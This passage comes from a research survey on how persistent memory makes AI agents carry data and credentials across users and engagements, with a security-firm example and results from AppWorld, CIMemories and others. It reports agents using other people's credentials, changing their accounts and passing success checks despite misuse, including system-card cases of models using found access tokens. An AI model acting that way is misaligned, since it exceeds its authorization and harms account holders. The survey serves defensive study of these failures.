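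*PersistBench* put memories directly into the prompt, without a memory product, and did not test agents that use tools. Zhang and colleagues ran the 200 wrong-domain cases through A-MEM, Mem0, MemOS and OpenClaw, each with its own search. The choice of product made much less difference than the choice of model. With GPT-5.1, the failure rate ranged from 1.5% to 2% across the four products. It ranged from 19% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 71% to 81% with Qwen-3-8B, a small model.

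MemGate, a small neural network, adjusts each candidate memory's embedding based on the query before scoring it again. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, it cut failures from 27% to 3.5%, while the score on a separate test of useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. So a search can avoid much of the trade-off that a threshold imposes. But MemGate uses only the embeddings of the query and the memory. It has no record of which client gave permission for what, and would score two notes that differ only in that respect much the same.

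### CIMemories: the right subject and the wrong detail

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied what models reveal to other people when all their memories are in the context window. They created 10 invented users with about 147 personal details each, and gave the model about 46 tasks per user, such as writing to a landlord or applying for a loan. A detail that is necessary in one message, such as a user's blood pressure in a letter to a doctor, can be out of place in another, such as a letter to a financial adviser.

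GPT-5 played three people, with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The model under test then wrote each message five times. A detail counts as a violation if it appears in any version of any message for which it was labelled inappropriate. Completeness is the share of necessary details that the model included.

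| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

This is a worst-case measure. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a detail each time, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A 5% chance per attempt becomes 23% over five attempts. The measure can also only rise as tasks are added. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, its violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and writing each message five times brought them to 25.1%. So even when the rate per message is low, the chance that a given detail eventually gets out can be high, and a client would care about that eventual chance.

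In these errors, models identified the right subject but not the right details within it, which Mireshghallah and colleagues call a granularity failure. In letters to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial details the letters needed, but also 14.3% of those that didn't belong. Models also revealed specific identifiers, such as the case number of a user's divorce in a message to an employer's benefits office.

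An agent working for Client B could make a similar error by correctly judging that backup credentials were relevant but mentioning the wrong client's. The more direct parallel is Client A's password appearing in Client B's report, since the test measures what a model writes to someone, not whether it logs in anywhere.

Stricter instructions made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate details but also omit more necessary ones. Reasoning before answering worked better. A version of Qwen-3 that reasons had fewer violations than one that doesn't, and its answers were almost as complete. Larger models improved on smaller ones only up to a point.

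Training can reduce the problem further. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method for training a model to judge which details suit the task. After 48 tasks on *CIMemories*, a small Qwen3 model had revealed about 26% of the details inappropriately at least once. With the training, that share stayed below 5%. The test's labels are based on widely shared social expectations, such as keeping a divorce out of a letter to an employer. Whether a password from March is still usable in April depends on a contract, so the model could apply the same kind of judgement only if the contract's terms were also in its context window.

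## When a retrieved credential is used

The fourth premise is that the agent acts on what it retrieves. In the results from So and colleagues outlined earlier, agents rarely used another person's password when an ordinary search returned it, but usually did when it had replaced the user's own. Whether the premise holds seems to depend on what else is in memory and how the note is worded.

### Three events in a simulated world

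The experiments ran in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. The agent writes short programs that call the apps' functions. Each task comes from one user, whose name, email address and phone number appear before the task in the prompt. The agent logs in to an account with a username and password and receives a token, a temporary pass that it attaches to later requests. Each token belongs to one account, so the researchers could tell whose account every request went to.

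The agent never needs another user's password, because it can always look up the right one through a function that AppWorld provides. It has no way to ask the user a question. The researchers built their store of 763 logins from the users' histories and measured three events:

- Exposure (*E*): the prompt contains another user's credential for an app that the task requires.
- Behaviour (*B*): at least one of the agent's requests carries another user's token.
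- State (*S*): the other user's account has changed by the end of the run. The check covers only records that the account holder alone can write, such as orders and sent emails. It misses anything the agent merely read, and any change it later undid.

The rate of harm is the product of three factors:

$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

A product like this ordinarily gives only the chance that all three events happen in the same run. It equals the total rate of changed accounts if no account can change without misuse and no misuse can happen without exposure. For this reason, So and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, discussed earlier, is that an agent can get another user's token only from a credential in its prompt. The second is that the records they checked change only through the account holder's own session. None of these records changed in 675 runs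 in which memory held nobody else's credential.

In the main stress test, described below, every prompt given to DeepSeek contained another user's credential. The model used it in 31 of 35 runs, and 10 of those 31 changed the other account:

$$1 \times \frac{31}{35} \times \frac{10}{31} = \frac{10}{35} \approx 0.29$$

A study that counted only exposure would have reported 100%.

Neither assumption is safe in security testing. An agent can find a password on the network it is testing, not in memory, and a server can change without a login, for instance when a scan crashes it. The formula would then cover only the harm done through remembered credentials.

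### When the search chooses the notes

The five retrieved notes exposed another user's credential for 84.7% of the required apps, but DeepSeek used one in at most 3 of 60 runs. With other note wordings and search methods, the exposure rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%.

Claude Sonnet 5 was tested only with notes worded as facts about the current user, and it did not act in another user's account in any of 30 runs. Notes written by a language model led to no misuse either. A usable password belonging to someone else was among the top five results for 57 of 60 tasks when these notes named the owner, but for only 7 when they did not, so the absence of misuse in the latter case is weak evidence.

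For 79.5% of the required apps, every retrieved note belonged to somebody else, so the agents usually couldn't have avoided mistakes by picking the right password from the notes. They could still look up the right password, but they could also do that in the stress test, where they mostly didn't.

The wording and number of retrieved notes seem to matter more. With the five notes reworded as the user's own records, DeepSeek misused a credential in 8 of 60 runs. With the same wording but only the top note, misuse rose to between 34 and 36 of 60 runs across three repeats for DeepSeek, and reached 19 of 30 for Sonnet. When there are several logins under different people's usernames, the model can compare them and may doubt that they all belong to the user, which it can't do with only one.

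Retrieving one note instead of five made misuse more than four times as common here, even though it can only reduce exposure, so retrieving less does not necessarily make an agent safer.

### One wrong password among the right ones

For the stress test, the researchers gave the agent a memory with the user's own passwords for two to six apps, then replaced one of them with another user's working login. A heading described the list as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The only warning was that the username didn't match the name at the top of the prompt. An agent using the login was arguably following instructions, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

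Each of the seven models misused another user's credential in 80–94% of its 35 runs and changed that user's account in 4 to 15 of them. Restoring the current user's own credential alongside the wrong one reduced misuse from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to none for Sonnet. Offering three other people's credentials instead of one helped less, reducing misuse to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet.

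The damage varied by app. When DeepSeek, Sonnet or GPT-5.4 misused an Amazon login, it changed the other person's account in about half of the runs (31 of 58). On Gmail, the agents usually only read the other person's mail (21 of 29), which the check on account changes doesn't count. Agents seldom looked at whose account they were in. In an earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek opened the account's profile after 12 of 98 wrong logins, and Sonnet after 5 of 116.

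AppWorld's official success test also missed some of these errors. The same three models passed it in 29 runs while using another user's token. In 19 of the 28 such runs with detailed records, the other user's account had changed. In one, a user named Andrew asked for earbuds. DeepSeek logged in as Katie, charged the earbuds to her saved card and had them sent to her address, and the run passed all nine checks.

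The same blind spot appears outside AppWorld. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks that score completion separately from whether the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, including some in which they completed the task. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The AppWorld agents could not consult the user.

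### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses authority it got from one party on behalf of another. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

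Hardy attributes the error to the fact that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own folder permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would write its debugging output using a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for that file.

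*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the problem in terms of a set *R* of permitted pairs, each consisting of a party and something it may access:

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad\text{and}\quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

An employee who can't open the salary database, for example, might ask an agent that can. Client A's server only partly fits this pattern. The engagement for Client B gives no right to enter the server, but the agent's own permission has also ended, and it can get in only because the password still works.

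*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways an agent differs from a compiler: its decision is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, its authority may pass through many people and programs, and a harmful request can arrive inside a document or email. The first difference applies in AppWorld, where the same model with the same password misused it in nearly every run or in none, depending on the wording of the note. The third does not apply there because nobody is attacking the agent.

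### Naming the owner

A note that names a credential's owner gives the agent information that Hardy's compiler lacked. The tests used two main styles of note. A record lists the app, username and password. An episode is a sentence such as "Earlier session: logged into Gmail", followed by the username and password. The owner's name appeared as a tag at the end of a record, or within the sentence of an episode ("Earlier session for Norman Smith"). One version also had a warning in the heading that earlier sessions were sometimes for other users. The table gives the number of runs out of 35 in which each model used the other person's token.

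| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner tag | Record, owner tag and caution | Episode, no owner | Episode, owner named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

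The last two columns differ only in the name, so they isolate its effect. Including an earlier set of 30 tasks for two of the models, misuse fell from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Four models account for 91 of the 92 cases. The other three rarely acted on an episode note with or without a name, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of naming.

On 35 tasks in which the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused 17 of the notes that didn't name the owner and none of those that did, so matching the owner's name against the username can't explain the effect. Naming only the other person's entry worked as well as naming every entry. The effect depended partly on the line identifying the user. Agents misused named notes in 9 of 95 runs without that line and in 1 of 390 with it.

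A tag at the end of a record was much less reliable. It eliminated misuse by Grok but barely affected Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b. Putting the owner at the start of the record instead cut misuse from 23 runs to 4 for DeepSeek and from 28 to 3 for Sonnet. The two versions also differ in punctuation and phrasing, so position may not fully explain the difference.

In one task, Denise asked Sonnet to star certain email threads, but the Gmail login in memory was Norman's. When a tag on the memory named Norman as the owner, Sonnet logged in as Norman and changed 54 of his threads. When the remembered sentence itself named him, Sonnet tried Denise's username with Norman's password, got an error, and then looked up Denise's own.

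Instructing the agent to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person making the request helped less than naming the owner in the record. With unlabelled records, the instruction reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. When a record is unlabelled, the model has only the username to go on when checking ownership.

When every stored password was correct, the three models tested with named episode notes completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than they did with no memory. They also looked up the password despite having it in memory in 14 to 26 runs, compared with 8 or 9 for records. The episode format, rather than the owner's name, probably caused the extra look-ups. Unnamed episodes led to about as many, while DeepSeek and Sonnet looked up the password in only 10 runs each when given records that began with the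 owner's name.

### Wrong labels and unverified claims

A label helps only if it is right. When the researchers labelled the other person's credential with the requesting user's name, DeepSeek used it in 13 of 35 runs with episode notes and Sonnet in 19. With the name at the start of a record, they used it in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with an unlabelled record tested at the same time (30 and 28).

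Correct labels can also help an agent find the wrong account. With the original prompt, DeepSeek and Sonnet never entered a named person's Gmail account. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed to be authorised to manage that account, DeepSeek entered it in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8, though nothing verified the claim.

So and colleagues conclude that the software should take the owner's name from an authenticated session when it writes the note. Identifying the owner afterwards is difficult. A language model given a list of all 99 users identified the owner of 69% of the notes that did not name one, but it identified none of the owners whose usernames were phone numbers. It would probably do no better with a passage that contains a password but no client's name.

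The researchers treat labels as a second layer of protection behind access control and are cautious about generalizing their results. All the main experiments used one simulated environment, mostly with notes generated from templates, while real memories are written freely by models and mix many users and apps. They designed the stress test to isolate the effect of wording, and it doesn't estimate how often misuse happens in practice. They made the comparison of named and unnamed notes their main one only after collecting most of the data, so they call that finding exploratory, though it appeared again with two models in a second run.

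Shared memory caused no extra access to other customers' records in the simulated shop mentioned earlier, where the agent has to confirm a customer's identity before acting. So et al. take this as a sign that the problem has limits, but not as proof that memory is safe there.

### Knowing the owner and using the credential anyway

Agents have also used credentials that they knew belonged to someone else. Anthropic reports one case in the system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6. During internal use, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it knew belonged to another user, and used it.

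Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested a similar situation. They continued 100 real programming sessions, with a second model playing the user and supplying the results of commands. In the test, the agent's own credential fails, and a nearby file contains a named colleague's working one. Three models each used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that "switching accounts might be risky", then switched. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to undo the change.

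These rates may be too low because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. The agent also had to find the credential for itself, whereas in AppWorld the prompt contained the password and permission to log in with it. But in both settings the agent had no working credential of its own when it used someone else's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related case in which a user had asked a model to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, the model searched hidden folders for saved access tokens and copied them to another machine. This case concerns permission more than ownership, because the user hadn't authorised those actions, whoever owned the tokens. OpenAI says the overall rate of such behaviour is low.

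### Client A's password in Client B's test

A new engagement can easily resemble the stress test. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) describes a system that starts each job in a fresh environment, with only the credentials meant for that job, and deletes those credentials at the end. Some clients provide no credentials, because they want to know what an outsider could do. If an agent working for such a client had persistent memory, the only backup password available to it in April could be Client A's. An entry that read "Backup server: 192.0.2.15, password PASSWORD" would be much like the unlabelled record that all seven models used.

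This is an inference, and the two settings differ in ways that affect the risk. The AppWorld agents could always look up the right password, but a tester often can't. On the other hand, both AppWorld users have accounts with the same mail service, so the wrong login works immediately. Client A's password is for a server at a different address from the one in Client B's task, so the agent would have to leave Client B's systems to use it successfully.

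A more likely mistake is to try Client A's password on Client B's server. The login would normally fail, but Client B's server would still have received the password. The main AppWorld measure doesn't count failed logins because they produce no token. A second measure counts every run in which the agent submitted another user's username, and some models do worse on it. With unnamed episode notes, GPT-6 Sol never acted in another person's account but submitted that person's username in 19 of 35 runs. GPT-6 Luna acted in another person's account in 1 run and submitted the username in 11.

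When the notes named the credential's owner, only Sonnet submitted the other person's username, in 3 runs. In another 3 of 105 runs by three models, the agent first sent the other person's password with the user's own username, as happened with Denise and Norman. Naming the owner therefore greatly reduces this kind of disclosure but doesn't eliminate it.

The firm's nearest equivalent of a named note would be "Earlier session for Client A: logged into the backup server", with each new session also stating which client it is for. So and colleagues tested only people's names, and a client's name may not work as well. If Client A hired the firm again in June but excluded the backup server from the new engagement, the old note would still have the right client's name on it. The label would need to identify the engagement and its dates, and the model would have to compare them with the current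 scope.

Ownership is also a poor guide to what a security tester may do. In AppWorld, a password belongs to one person, and the agent should use it only for that person. The study did not cover authorised use of other people's accounts, which is part of a tester's job. The password the agent found for Client A never belonged to the firm or to the agent. Every engagement also begins with a statement that the agent is authorised to enter a client's systems, much like the sentence that led DeepSeek and Sonnet to enter a named person's Gmail. If the firm told the agent in April that it could use any backup credentials it had, a clear label on Client A's password might not stop the agent from using it.

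## How carryover changes as memory accumulates

The agents that So and colleagues tested had a store of fixed size, but a working agent's store grows with every job. In the security firm's first month, the agent has few notes, perhaps all about one client, so a test would find little carryover. A year later, the same test could give a very different result even if nobody had changed the model, its instructions or the search.

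If each past engagement has a 2% chance of leaving a note similar enough to a new task for the search to return it, the chance of getting back at least one such note is 2% after one engagement, 18% after ten and 64% after fifty. These figures are invented, and they assume that the search returns every note that is similar enough. Top-k retrieval returns only a fixed number, such as five notes from a store of 5,000, so closer matches can displace a similar note. As the store grows, the search can therefore become more likely to return some client's password, even as it becomes less likely to return Client A's.

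### The same requests against a growing memory

An experiment from May 2026 tested office assistants at many points along the way. The researchers used three streams of messages. They generated two of them, each about 4,000 messages long: one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories, and one for a university registrar's office, where several students have similar names. The third came from real emails at the energy company Enron. At every 200th message, the test went as follows:

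1. The researchers emptied the agent's memory and replayed the stream up to that point.
2. They froze the memory, so that the test could not add to it.
3. They gave the agent the same 40 requests, called probes, as at every other point.
4. They had the agent answer each probe again without any memory.
5. A language model judged both answers. A violation counted against memory only if it appeared in the answer with memory and not in the one without.

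For a memory design *a* that has seen *ℓ* messages, the violation rate over the set of probes *T* is

$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} U_a(x, \ell)$$

where *U* is 1 if memory caused a violation on probe *x* and 0 if it didn't. Keeping the probes fixed matters because the messages in a real stream change over time. If an agent made more mistakes in its sixth month, the cause might just be harder messages.

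Violations included leaks of personal information, promises the agent had no authority to make, and contradictions of known facts. In one case, the agent told a student who was about to graduate that she still needed 75 credits, a figure it had probably worked out from another student's record. In another, a student asked the agent to confirm a waiver, and it found an old approval in memory and announced a new approval. The second case is closer to Client A's, since the agent treated a past permission as current.

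The researchers compared eight memory designs. Failure rates rose most with designs that search the whole history by meaning, including *Generative Agents* and a plain embedding search, and reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the two generated streams. With a design that returns only the latest messages, the rate stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers chose probes that tend to produce failures, so these rates aren't estimates of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

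Recency-based memory is safer here because the amount it can expose never grows. It would keep Client A's password out of Client B's test if the agent had done enough other work in between, but by Friday it might also have lost a password it learned on Monday. Designs that often return summaries tended to have higher rates than those that return the original text, which fits the earlier evidence that rewriting can separate a fact from its conditions. But the comparison covers only eight designs, which differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of summaries.

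The rise could also have come from the order in which the agent received the messages. To check, the researchers shuffled the stream in blocks of 50 messages, and then message by message. The upward trend remained after both shuffles, so they attribute it mainly to the accumulated content. Order still mattered for some designs. MemTree, which merges notes into a tree of summaries, had substantially lower rates after the message-by-message shuffle.

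The reported rates are probably too high. A person who checked 855 pairs of answers agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had blamed on memory. The researchers argue that the judge's mistakes don't depend on how much the agent remembers and so can't explain the trend. But the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe answers written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it, so its error rate might rise further as memory accumulates. The Enron results are better evidence of the trend, because the judge made few mistakes there and the rates still rose, though from a lower level.

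### An agent that follows its own saved procedure

The same researchers ran a separate test on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. They planted credentials with unique values and searched for those exact values afterwards, so they did not need a judge to spot leaks. The 20 probes were jobs that a programmer might give an agent. In each, the agent's memory included a workflow note that the agent had saved and that was unsafe to follow. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes.

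Violations rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violations levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.

In the office streams, a longer history gave the search more opportunities to return something about the wrong person, which mainly raises P(exposed | survives) in the formula for the four premises. On OpenClaw and SecLaw, by contrast, the harmful note was present from the start, and adding harmless notes made the agent more likely to follow it, which raises P(used | exposed). A firm could therefore see more misuse of a note that had been stored for months without causing trouble.

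The researchers suggest two reasons: the model may pay less attention to any one note when there are many, and routine notes about work with credentials may make handling them seem normal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a comparison that helps to separate these explanations. They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On a set of requests for web agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% without the experience and 51% with it. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the retrieved experience, it carried out 38%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22% with experience, and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions.

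Content therefore seems to matter more than length, at least for short additions. The agents retrieved only three entries at a time, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length at 20,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mostly to records of completed tasks, which show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Records of successful logins might make a security agent more willing to attempt a doubtful login, even if the records contained no passwords.

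In the household tasks, unsafe behaviour rose quickly at first and then stayed high. Retrieving more entries also made agents less safe. Extra notes had the opposite effect in So and colleagues' tests, but those notes recorded logins under different people's usernames. Records of finished tasks, by contrast, all encourage the agent to go ahead.

Carryover can also grow suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a programming agent's success rate on harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it had accumulated memory, and argues that particular incidents in an agent's past can trigger such changes. If so, a single incident could affect an agent's later behavior more than many ordinary sessions.

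### One user's conventions in another user's answers

Carryover can cause errors even when it exposes no secrets. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database agent. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which the agent saves. Another user later asks the same question but means the calendar year. Using the saved definition, the agent answers 2 when the right answer is 0.

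The researchers wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They paired each one with up to three related tasks from other users, using only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention in memory, and counted how often adding the convention changed the result. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and worked with two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace.

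| Setting | Meaning of a term | Handling of data | Way of working | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital database MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| Hospital database eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Slack workspace | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

These overall rates of 57% to 71% are shares of changed answers, not of leaked passwords, and they come from conventions written to conflict with the later tasks. The agent had only one harmful convention to pick up each time, so the study doesn't measure whether carryover grows as memory accumulates. It does show that a single stored conversation was enough to change most of the results.

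On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question. In the firm's case, Client A might ask the agent to skip servers with "test" in their names. If the agent applied that rule to Client B, it would skip machines it should have checked, and Client B would get a report that looked complete.

### Repeating past work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a general tendency behind results like these, which they call experience-following. When a new request closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble that record's output. A larger store makes close matches easier to find, so an agent with a long history has more opportunities to copy earlier outputs.

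Copying helps when the old work was right, but otherwise the agent repeats the mistake, saves the new run, and may later copy that run too. The researchers tested four rules for what to save, using an agent that queries medical records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks in network traffic. All three agents started with a small set of examples and ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. The figures are rates of correct or successful results.

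| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The medical agent did worse with about 2,400 records of its own work than with the 100 it started with. With about 1,000 correct records, it did more than twice as well. The quality of the records mattered more than their number for this agent, but quality made little difference to the network agent. The network agent only classifies traffic and does not test systems, so it is a poor stand-in for the firm's agent despite the related subject.

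Checking for correctness wouldn't solve the firm's problem, because the login for Client A worked. Copying should also be strongest here, because the April request closely resembles the March one. In the 2026 version of their study, Xiong and colleagues note that some past runs can mislead an agent even though they seem correct. Client A's login would be an example.

### When the kind of work changes

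Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, tested an agent that learned one kind of task and then moved to another. In a text game about housework, the agent first had to put an object somewhere, and then had to clean the object before putting it there. In a simple grid world, it first had to reach objects, pick them up and open doors, and then only had to find things. The agent saved either full records of its actions or general lessons that a model drew from those records. The table shows its success on the second task.

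| Game and type of memory | Practised only the second task | Practised the first task, then the second |
|---|---|---|
| Housework, full records | 80.5% | 71.0% |
| Housework, general lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% |
| Grid world, full records | 53.5% | 46.0% |
| Grid world, general lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% |

Full records worked better as long as the task stayed the same, but records from the earlier task interfered with the later one. In the housework game, an old record would show the agent taking an object and putting it down without the cleaning step. General lessons, such as where to look first, helped in both games. An evaluation on a single kind of task would have favoured the full records and not revealed the interference. Each figure comes from two runs of 100 test cases, so chance may account for part of any one difference.

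With full records in the housework game, success dropped by 26.1 points on the difficult cases, which the agent couldn't solve without memory, and rose by 4.6 points on the rest. An agent that doesn't know what to do relies more on what it retrieves. The firm's agent would therefore be most likely to follow Client A's notes when it got stuck on Client B's server.

Changing tasks can hurt performance but does not always, and the order of the tasks also matters. When agents learned the harder task first, full records did almost no harm in the housework game and helped in the grid world. Xiong and colleagues likewise found only a small loss when they gave agents three groups of tasks, one group at a time, provided the agents saved only correct work.

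Later work can also make earlier notes harder to retrieve. In one version of the grid world test, the agent stored each lesson separately. After it learned the second task, its success on the first fell by 10 points because the search kept returning newer, nearly identical lessons, even though the old ones were still stored. This competition between notes, described at the start of the section, could help or hurt the firm. A run of similar jobs for Client B might keep the agent from retrieving Client A's password, or just as easily the note that says the password has expired.

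A longer test gave similar results. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight memory designs through sequences of 100 tasks, repeating the same probe every 6 to 12 tasks. They first measured which tasks help with which others, so they could make most of a history either helpful or unhelpful to the probe. On programming tasks, four of the eight designs scored lower on average than the same model without memory, whether the history was mostly helpful or mostly unhelpful.

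The researchers also measured forgetting, which is how far later probe scores fell below the score after a short helpful warm-up. For a plain embedding search on the programming tasks, the average shortfall was 18.1 points with the unhelpful histories and 11.5 with the helpful ones. An agent's scores can fall even when most of its new experience is relevant. In a preliminary study, changing only the order of the tasks changed which agents performed best.

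*When Memories Collide* reports that interference between old and new memories when the subject changed was concentrated in a minority of entries. If the same is true in security work, an average over the whole memory store would be a poor measure of the risk from a single stored password that still works.

### More memory can supply the right entry

A larger store also has more useful notes, and several studies found that agents improve as their store grows. *MemGuard* (2026) describes tests in which a single memory grew over a series of tasks. An agent using ReasoningBank, which saves lessons from past work, gradually overtook the same agent without memory.

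In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), agents drew on stores of different sizes that held records of other agents' work. On household tasks, the success rate rose steadily as the store grew. On simulated websites, it dipped with a half-size store, then rose to 20.9% with the full store, compared with 18.2% without retrieval. The paper suggests that a medium-sized store is big enough to return plausible but unhelpful records but too small to reliably contain a good one.

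The firm's agent could go through a similar phase with each new client. On the first day of Client B's test, the store may have many notes on other clients' backup servers and none on Client B's. Once the agent has found and saved Client B's own password, the search can return it. That should help a lot, as restoring the user's own credential did in So and colleagues' stress test. More notes from other clients may teach the agent a better way to test backups, but none of them contains a password that it is allowed to use on Client B's server.

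Retrieving more relevant entries doesn't guarantee better results. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the relevance scores of retrieved entries kept rising as the memory grew, but performance was best at an intermediate size, after software had merged similar entries. If a firm tracked only relevance scores, its memory would appear to improve even after the agent's work had stopped improving.

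### Early tests that point the wrong way

A test with a short history can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 people who each talked with an assistant in 80 sessions. Every five sessions, a model read the accumulated summaries and tried to infer 24 facts about the person, such as age and income. By the later sessions, it inferred more of them correctly when the assistant had consulted its memory during the conversations, and the gap generally widened. In earlier sessions, using memory could look safer, and with one model, Qwen3.8-27B, it did for up to about half of the 80 sessions.

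The record grew more slowly at first because conversations with memory were shorter. This reversed because the assistant brought up things it had recorded or guessed, people confirmed them or let them pass, and the next summary recorded them as facts. When the researchers removed such mentions from the assistant's replies, the number of facts newly inferred over ten sessions fell from 96 to 58 per 1,000. A pilot with eight real people gave results in the same direction as the simulation.

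This study covers one person's record, but the same loop could occur at a security firm with several clients. For example, the agent might remark during Client B's test that the backup account is probably the same one it used before. If the tester doesn't object, the session summary may wrongly label the account as Client B's.

Which memory design performs best can also depend on when it is tested. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared five designs on the invented chats and emails of six users. After three weeks of history, the best was a short set of notes that a model kept within a size limit. By nine weeks, its recall of early facts had fallen from 96% to 72% because the model had dropped old notes to make room, and a design that linked facts and recorded their sources had overtaken it with 90%. Spencer has since released software that combines the two approaches. The test measures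 correct recall, not carryover, so a design that drops old notes might rank higher if the test also penalized recalling passwords that should not come back.

There is a trade-off between leaks and useful recall whatever the size of the memory store, and Lin and colleagues cite another evaluation in which a recall policy reduced both. The firm would learn more by giving the agent the same few tasks after one, ten and fifty engagements, and recording how often it recalled the right client's details and how often it recalled another client's.

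## Limiting what is kept and what comes back

To keep Client A's password out of Client B's test, the firm can avoid storing it, delete it when the engagement ends, or stop searches from returning it. These controls target the first, second and third premises of the argument for worrying about carryover. Each has a drawback, usually that the agent loses some memory it could legitimately have used.

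### A reference in place of the password

A credential vault is a service that stores passwords and keys and releases them under set rules. If the firm used one, the agent's March note could read "backup account on 192.0.2.15: vault entry A-17". To log in, the agent would send the entry number to the vault, which would check that the session belongs to Client A's engagement and that the date is no later than March 31. In April the request would fail. The first premise would be false for the password, though still true for the server's address. The fourth would be weaker, because an agent that retrieved the note would have nothing to log in with.

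The case for vault references is based on how they work rather than on measured results. Lin and colleagues describe a related design called MemPrivacy, which replaces sensitive words with placeholders before text leaves the user's device. The list that maps the placeholders back to the original words stays on the device. Both designs still store the secret, but in a place that a memory search does not cover.

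A vault helps only if it distinguishes between engagements. If it checked only the tester's identity, it would release Client A's password in April, because the same tester worked for both clients. The agent found the password by printing a configuration file, so it was already in the context window and the session log. The software would have to store it in the vault and also replace it in the log. Replacing it conflicts with designs like the newer PentestGPT, whose database accepts only exact excerpts of real output.

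### Redacting secrets

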